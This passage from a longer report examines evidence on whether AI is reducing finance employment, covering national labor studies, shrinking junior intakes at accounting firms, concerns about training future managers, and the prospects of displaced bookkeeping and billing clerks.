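The Yale Budget Lab tracks the share of US workers in each occupation and checks whether the mix is changing unusually fast. Its *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) found that the mix was changing slightly faster than in the past, but that the change had begun before AI became widespread at work. It also found no relationship between measures of AI exposure and employment or unemployment. A later update found no connection either, according to Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*.

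This is good evidence against mass displacement, but it is almost no help in judging what happened in finance departments. Billing clerks hold about 0.25% of US jobs. If half of them changed occupations, the national mix of occupations would change by only about an eighth of a percentage point. The Budget Lab's data also come from the government's small household survey.

*Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026), a Statistics Canada study, found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, both in jobs exposed to AI and in jobs that weren't. Some of the patterns it found began before AI became widespread, and it couldn't separate AI's effect from the pandemic's aftermath, rapid demographic change and trade tensions with the US.

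The Bank of Canada found that since 2019, unemployed people have had more trouble finding work in highly exposed occupations than in others, while workers in both groups have left or lost their jobs at about the same rate. This resembles the US pattern of less hiring without more layoffs, but the comparison starts three years before ChatGPT was released.

Youth unemployment in Canada is weaker evidence of AI's effect than it may seem. *The Weakest Link* (Royer and Tapp, 2026) found that the problem is concentrated among teenagers, with more than 20% of 15- to 19-year-olds unemployed by mid-2026. Few teenagers work as accountants or billing clerks, and the paper also found that a slowing economy is part of the explanation.

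French evidence is similarly inconclusive. Genre and Parpais report for the Banque de France that two-thirds of French firms with at least 20 employees used generative AI in early 2026, mainly in support functions, which normally include finance. The firms expected it to reduce employment moderately over the next three years. DG Trésor, the French Treasury, sees signs of slower employment among young workers but says that existing studies can't determine AI's total effect. It adds that the first redundancies due to AI are mainly in IT and the finance industry, which doesn't include other companies' finance departments, and that employers sometimes blame AI to hide other reasons.

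### Why do the studies disagree?

Brynjolfsson et al. and Humlum and Vestergaard both find falling employment among young people in jobs exposed to AI, and neither finds widespread job losses. They disagree mainly about whether AI caused the decline.

Much of the remaining disagreement arises because studies cover different age groups. In October 2022, 22- to 25-year-olds made up 7% of Danish accountants. If their number fell by 19% and the number of other accountants stayed the same, the total would fall by 1.3%. The decline would be large in a study of young workers but might not be detectable in a study of all accountants.

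Hiring can also change faster than headcount, because a cut in hiring reduces the number of staff only as people leave. Suppose a company employs 100 clerks, 10 leave each year, and it usually hires 10 to replace them. If it hires 8 instead, hiring falls by 20% at once, but the number of clerks falls by only 2% in the first year. Studies of hiring should therefore detect an effect of AI sooner than studies of employment, but hiring also falls more sharply in an ordinary slowdown.

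The starting date matters too. According to TheNote's *AI and the US labour market*, a European Central Bank analysis covering 2019 to 2025 found that US employment grew more slowly in occupations at high risk of replacement by AI than in those at low risk, with no matching difference in wages. Because the period includes the pandemic and three years before ChatGPT's release, other causes could account for a large part of the difference in employment growth. The ECB's *AI and the US Labour Market* describes AI's effect on total employment as muted so far.

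The choice of exposure measure explains little of the disagreement about young Americans' employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried five other measures, and on each of them young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 10% to 13%. The choice matters more for a single occupation, because accountants or billing clerks may be in the top fifth on one measure and lower on another.

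The most important difference between the studies may be how they measure adoption. The American study assumes that AI's effects fall on exposed jobs, so its estimate can include changes in those jobs that had other causes. The Danish study measures only differences between employers, so it can miss effects that all of them share. The true effect could lie between the two estimates.

### How long did earlier automation take?

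Computers reduced the number of US accounting clerks by 32% over 38 years, or about 1% a year. The Danish study covers only the two years after ChatGPT's release, in which an occupation shrinking at that rate would lose about 2% of its jobs. Humlum and Vestergaard can rule out effects larger than 2% for their 11 occupations as a group, but not for accountants or office clerks separately. So if chatbots started replacing accounting staff as fast as computers once did, the study probably wouldn't have detected it.

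Companies took time to reorganize around earlier technologies, and Humlum and Vestergaard think they may be doing the same with AI. In their survey, many of the new tasks that chatbots created involved fitting AI into existing work or checking its output. If this is an early phase, the lack of job losses in 2024 is weak evidence about whether there will be losses by 2028.

Early research on computers also shows why simple comparisons can mislead. In 1993 the economist Alan Krueger found that people who used computers at work earned more. Other economists later argued that this was because better-paid people were more likely to use computers. Humlum and Vestergaard found the same pattern with chatbots in Denmark, where people who used them with their employer's encouragement earned about 9% more than comparable non-users, but the difference already existed before ChatGPT.

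### How much of the evidence is about finance jobs?

Very little of the American evidence is about finance jobs. Accountants, bookkeeping clerks, billing clerks and bill collectors are all in the fifth of occupations that Brynjolfsson and colleagues rank as most exposed to AI, and financial managers and analysts are in the next fifth. Young workers in these jobs therefore belong to the group whose employment fell by 11%. But the paper's charts of individual occupations cover jobs such as software development, customer service and stock clerking, and none in finance. The average decline may not apply to finance jobs, because young people's employment rose in about 30% of the occupations in the most exposed fifth.

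The results by education suggest that young clerks may be more affected than young accountants. In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree, which probably include most finance clerks, young people's employment fell in the jobs most exposed to AI and grew in the least exposed. The same gap appeared among workers up to age 30, so a few years' experience may protect clerks less than it protects graduates. In occupations where at least 70% have a degree, which probably include accountants, young people's employment fell overall, and the gap between the most and least exposed jobs was smaller.

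Data on how people use Claude suggest the opposite. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where users tend to hand whole tasks to Claude rather than work through them with it, and accounting and auditing are among the occupations where they do this most.

At most, these studies show that US employers in the ADP data have hired unusually few young people in a group of occupations that includes most finance jobs, and that AI is a plausible cause. Applying the 19% gap to bookkeepers or accountants is a guess, but it gives a sense of scale. If 7% of the 1.53 million US bookkeeping clerks are aged 22 to 25, the same share as among Danish accountants, and AI caused the entire gap, it would have eliminated about 20,000 bookkeeping jobs in three and a half years. At its earlier rate of decline of 1% a year, the occupation would have lost more than 50,000 jobs over the same period without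 AI.

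## What happens to junior staff and their training?

Some large accounting firms are hiring fewer juniors, and most finance chiefs expect their own teams to shift away from junior roles. People in finance worry that too few accountants will then learn enough to check AI's work. The worry is reasonable, but there is little evidence for or against it, and nobody seems to have properly tested a remedy. The worry is mostly about graduates on the way to senior posts. Clerks, who usually aren't on that path, may have more to lose.

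### What routine work taught

Junior accountants traditionally learned by reconciling accounts, entering data and working through the month-end close, according to *Companies risk a CFO talent crisis by automating junior finance roles* (Birchall, Fortune, 2026).

People learn what errors look like by doing reconciliations. Suppose a trainee at the chair maker finds that the list of unpaid invoices totals $900 less than the ledger. An experienced colleague would notice that 900 is divisible by 9, which is typical when somebody has swapped two digits, such as by typing $4,500 instead of $5,400. If the gap were $1,200, the colleague might look for a $600 credit note entered on the wrong side, because that mistake creates a gap of twice the note's amount.

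Trainees learn how the business works by handling invoice queries and checking variances. A trainee who asks the factory why repair costs doubled in March may find out that it had switched to a cheaper glue. If the factory changes glue again two years later and an AI agent forecasts no change in repairs, that person has a reason to doubt the forecast, while someone who has only read finished reports might not.

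Catherine Birkett, finance chief of the payments company GoCardless, told Birchall that she worries about how future controllers and finance chiefs will learn. Mark Freebairn, who recruits finance chiefs for the search firm Odgers, is more worried that companies will train too few people. A company with 100 finance managers who each stay for 20 years needs five new ones a year. If it trains only two a year, it can eventually fill only 40 of the 100 posts from its own ranks, even if every trainee succeeds. It could hire the rest from competitors, but Freebairn points out that this won't work if they have cut their trainees too. The problem would be smaller if AI also reduced the number of managers a company needs.

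### Does automation make accountants worse at their jobs?

The best evidence that automation can erode accountants' skills comes from a single company. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) studied an accounting firm that used software to account for its clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machines. When the firm stopped using the software, its accountants couldn't do the work themselves, which caused major problems for clients, according to iTnews' *AI and skillsets*.

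A firm can avoid that problem by keeping the software. But Rinta-Kahila and colleagues also found that staff became complacent about checking the software's output, and that workers and managers may both fail to notice such a decline. This matters more with AI, because people are supposed to keep doing the checking. Choi and Xie similarly found that junior accountants were more likely to accept doubtful suggestions, though juniors have presumably always been worse at checking.

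Most of the other evidence is executives' opinions. BCG, a consulting firm that sells advice on reorganizing work around AI, surveyed 70 senior executives in several industries. Half said their organizations were already losing skills because of AI, and 53% (about 37 people) mentioned slower development of junior staff. The survey wasn't specifically about finance.

### Are employers hiring fewer juniors?

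Companies rarely publish how many junior finance staff they hire, so most of the figures come from accounting firms. Those figures are still relevant because many corporate accountants train at accounting firms first.

In the UK, the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) hired fewer graduates and apprentices in 2025 than in 2023, according to Oman Observer's *Accountancy firms cull 1,100 graduate positions* (2025). PwC's UK hiring held steady in 2026, according to Harris-Davison's *PwC chief* (2026). Grant Thornton, a smaller firm with a private equity investor, planned a large increase, according to Oman Observer's *Major accountancy firm plans 30% graduate hiring* (2026). PwC's US firm plans the steepest cut, according to a leaked presentation described in Entrepreneur's *A Big 4 Firm Is Cutting Back on Entry-Level Hiring*.

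| Firm | Earlier intake | Later intake | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Big Four, UK | 6,500 (2023) | 5,400 (2025) | –17% |
| PwC, UK | About 1,300 (2025) | About 1,300 (2026) | Little or none |
| Grant Thornton, UK | About 260 (2025) | 340 (2026, planned) | +30% |
| PwC, US | 3,242 (fiscal 2025) | 2,197 (fiscal 2028, planned) | –32% |

Each of the Big Four planned to hire at least 1,000 juniors in the UK in 2026, and EY planned to hire 1,600, according to *Why we still need junior accountants in the age of AI* (2026) by ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, mainly in England and Wales. These plans add up to at least 4,600 hires, but that minimum is too low to show whether the decline has ended.

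The US figures are more encouraging but less reliable. Firms that answered a survey by the AICPA, the American accountants' institute, hired 11,985 new graduates in 2024, and 75% of firms expected to hire at least as many in 2025, according to the Journal of Accountancy. Too few firms responded for the AICPA to estimate a national total, according to Accounting Today's *Accounting grad numbers continue to decline*.

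For corporate finance teams, the evidence is mainly forecasts. In a survey reported by WICPA, most finance chiefs expected a shift away from junior roles. Oliver Wyman Forum's *The CFO Agenda 2026* (2026), which presents the same survey, reports that only 8% of the finance chiefs surveyed had deployed AI tools or agents at scale. In the survey, 30% expected lower headcount. That figure may understate the expected cuts because the 61% described as expecting "flat" headcount include those who expected a fall of less than 10%, according to CFO Dive.

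Brian Spaans, finance chief of the Dutch digital bank Bunq, told Birchall that he still hires graduates and that they can start on analysis much earlier because machines do the repetitive work.

### Fewer jobs or fewer applicants?

A shortage of applicants isn't the reason for the smaller junior intakes in the UK. With a shortage, there should be few applicants for each job, and starting pay should rise. But PwC received 60,000 applications, 35% more than a year earlier, for 2,000 entry-level places in its 2026 intake, and top consultancies have been freezing starting salaries, according to The Irish Times' *PwC UK applications jump 35% in graduate jobs drought* (2026). (The 2,000 places don't match the 1,300 hires, possibly because the two figures cover different programs.)

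In the US, supply did shrink. Universities awarded 55,152 accounting degrees in 2023–24, down 6.6% from the year before, which followed a 9.6% drop. But students may have avoided accounting because employers wanted fewer accountants. Friedman, Sutherland and Vetter (2024), in *Technological Investment and Accounting*, tested this with data on US workers with business degrees from 2009 to 2019. They compared employment and pay in industries that increased their software spending by different amounts. With an 11% increase, a typical year's growth, the number of jobs changed as follows:

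| Degree subject | Increase in jobs |
| --- | --- |
| Finance | 2.4% |
| Other business subjects | 1.7% |
| Accounting | 0.8% |

Finance graduates' pay rose with software spending, while accounting graduates' pay, if anything, fell slightly, which doesn't suggest a shortage of accounting graduates. Accounting graduates' median pay was about $5,000 below finance graduates' in 2009 and $17,000 below in 2021. As the gap grew, more students chose finance over accounting.

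Causation could also run the other way, since *Business Software Adoption Through the Lens of Directed Technological Change* found that scarce labor can lead companies to adopt business software. But scarcity alone wouldn't explain why accountants' pay fell behind. The bigger limitation is that the data end before generative AI, so they show only that older software could discourage people from entering the profession.

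Claims of a severe shortage continue. *Accounting talent shortage surges* (Cohn, 2026) reports that companies had an average of 17 open accounting and finance roles in 2026, up from five in 2025 and two in 2024. A rise this steep could easily come from surveying larger companies, and the number of open roles doesn't show what pay employers were offering.

Students are returning to accounting. Enrollment in four-year US accounting programs rose 8.9% in spring 2026, to 205,180, the third annual increase in a row, according to AICPA's *U.S. Accounting Undergraduate Enrollment Continues to Outpace Growth Rate for Business Majors* (2026). More people passed all four sections of the CPA licensing exam in 2025 than in any year since 2017 except 2023, when candidates rushed to finish before the exam changed. The AICPA, which promotes accounting careers, credits growing interest in the profession,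 but some students may be avoiding computing. Computer science enrollment at four-year colleges fell 12.4% in fall 2026, according to National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026). Many of the new accounting students will graduate around 2028, when PwC plans to hire a third fewer accounting graduates in the US.

### Is AI the reason?

PwC's executives disagree about whether AI explains the firm's lower junior hiring. Paul Griggs, the US chief, says the firm is hiring fewer junior accountants and consultants and more data scientists (Stan, 2026, *PwC is hiring fewer consultants as AI reshapes the job*). People Matters reports that the firm's internal US documents mention both AI and offshoring. Marco Amitrano, the UK chief, said in October 2026 that AI was not a valid explanation for lower hiring, and blamed the economy and weak investment. A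 year earlier, he had said that both technology and the economy were putting graduate hiring under pressure (Fore, 2025). PwC advises clients on AI and also needs to attract graduates, so it has reasons both to exaggerate and to play down AI's effect on hiring.

More useful evidence comes from a study of more than 76 million job postings by public companies from 2014 to 2023, described by UNC Kenan-Flagler, a business school. As companies hired people with both accounting and AI skills, they reduced their demand for traditional accounting roles. Most of that period came before ChatGPT, and companies might have made both changes while reorganizing for other reasons. Still, together with the employment gap for young Americans in jobs exposed to AI, the study makes AI a plausible part of the explanation. The UK decline looks more like a result of weak demand for consulting.

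### Can juniors learn some other way?

In *AI is rewriting the entry-level finance job* (Estrada, 2026), James Tucker, who leads BCG's corporate finance and strategy work, suggests giving the remaining manual work to fewer people. He estimates that about 10% of reconciliations are hard to automate. If ten juniors used to do 1,000 reconciliations a month, each had about ten hard ones. After automation, two juniors could do 50 hard ones each. They might learn faster than their predecessors, although easy cases also teach people what a normal reconciliation looks like. But the company would have trained two people instead of ten, so this would not address the shortage of future managers that Freebairn describes.

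Tucker also recommends letting juniors sit in on real decisions and rotating them between finance and the rest of the business. Through rotation, juniors could learn what they used to learn from invoice queries and variance checks, since someone who has spent three months at a factory will know how it runs.

PwC UK has kept some routine work that it could have automated or sent abroad. Phillippa O'Connor, its chief people officer, told the Financial Times that the firm had considered hiring fewer juniors but then asked how it would train managers three to five years later. Training juniors this way costs money now, and another employer can hire them away once they are trained, so companies may leave the training to others.

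Deloitte UK is trying simulated audits. Trainees who started in September 2026 spend much of their first year on exams and practice cases, according to ICAEW's *How Deloitte is reshaping its audit training for the AI age* (2026). They do one cash reconciliation by hand and review another made by AI. Simulation has an advantage over real work because the trainer knows where the errors are, and a known error such as the law firm's $23,500 mistake would make a good exercise.

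Shell has juniors frame a problem and produce their own analysis before they use AI to improve it. BCG says that in early results, juniors ask better questions and progress faster toward independent work, but it gives no figures or comparison group. Deloitte plans to monitor its first group and has published no results. A firm could test this properly at fairly low cost by randomly assigning trainees to two kinds of training, giving everyone the same 20 AI-made reconciliations, five of them wrong, and counting how many errors each group found.

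There is slightly more evidence on what students should learn. Friedman and colleagues found that pay rose with software spending for accounting graduates who had a minor in computing, mathematics or engineering. Only about 2% of accounting graduates had such a minor, and they may have been unusually able.

Any damage from cutting junior hiring may take years to appear. One person told Jess Larsen, an adviser on workplace AI quoted by ICAEW, that many firms stopped taking apprentices in the 2008 financial crisis and struggled to find managers about five years later. If the same delay applied, firms that cut junior hiring in 2025 would begin to run short of managers around 2030.

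### What about the clerks?

Few clerks are training to be finance chiefs, and their jobs don't usually require the bachelor's degree that accountants need. In the US government's household survey, bookkeeping clerks have a median age of around 50, compared with about 42 for all workers, and more than four in five are women.

An older workforce makes it easier to cut jobs without layoffs. If half of the 1.53 million bookkeeping clerks are over 50 and retire evenly over the next 17 years, about 45,000 will retire each year. That is five times the yearly job loss that the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects. Finance executives expect one in nine routine clerical jobs to disappear within three years. If bookkeeping jobs disappeared at that rate, the loss would be about 57,000 a year, somewhat more than the number of retirements. But retirements won't necessarily happen at the companies that automate,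 so a company that replaces its whole receivables team may still lay off clerks who are years from retirement.

Nobody seems to have published figures on where finance clerks go after losing their jobs. The government surveys displaced workers about their new jobs and pay, but it reports the results for broad groups such as office and administrative support. Moving to similar work needn't mean a large pay cut, since the median billing clerk earns only about $2,200 a year less than the median bookkeeping clerk. But such work is hard to find when employers are also cutting customer service staff and secretaries.

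Older research on layoffs in general is discouraging. In 1993, economists Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan found that long-serving Pennsylvania workers who left struggling companies suffered lasting losses averaging 25% of their annual earnings. For a bookkeeping clerk on median pay, that would be about $12,700 a year. Those workers lost their jobs in a weak regional economy, so the loss for a clerk today could be smaller. But long-serving clerks also have knowledge that is worth little elsewhere, such as which customers always dispute the freight charge.

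Retraining as an accountant would raise pay by about $33,000 at the median, but a clerk who started at 50 and studied part-time for six years would have only about a decade to earn the higher pay. Friedman and colleagues found that pay fell for the oldest quarter of accounting graduates as software spending grew. Younger clerks have more time, but fewer seem to be enrolling. Accounting enrollment at two-year colleges and similar programs fell 3.2% in spring 2026, while enrollment in four-year programs grew.
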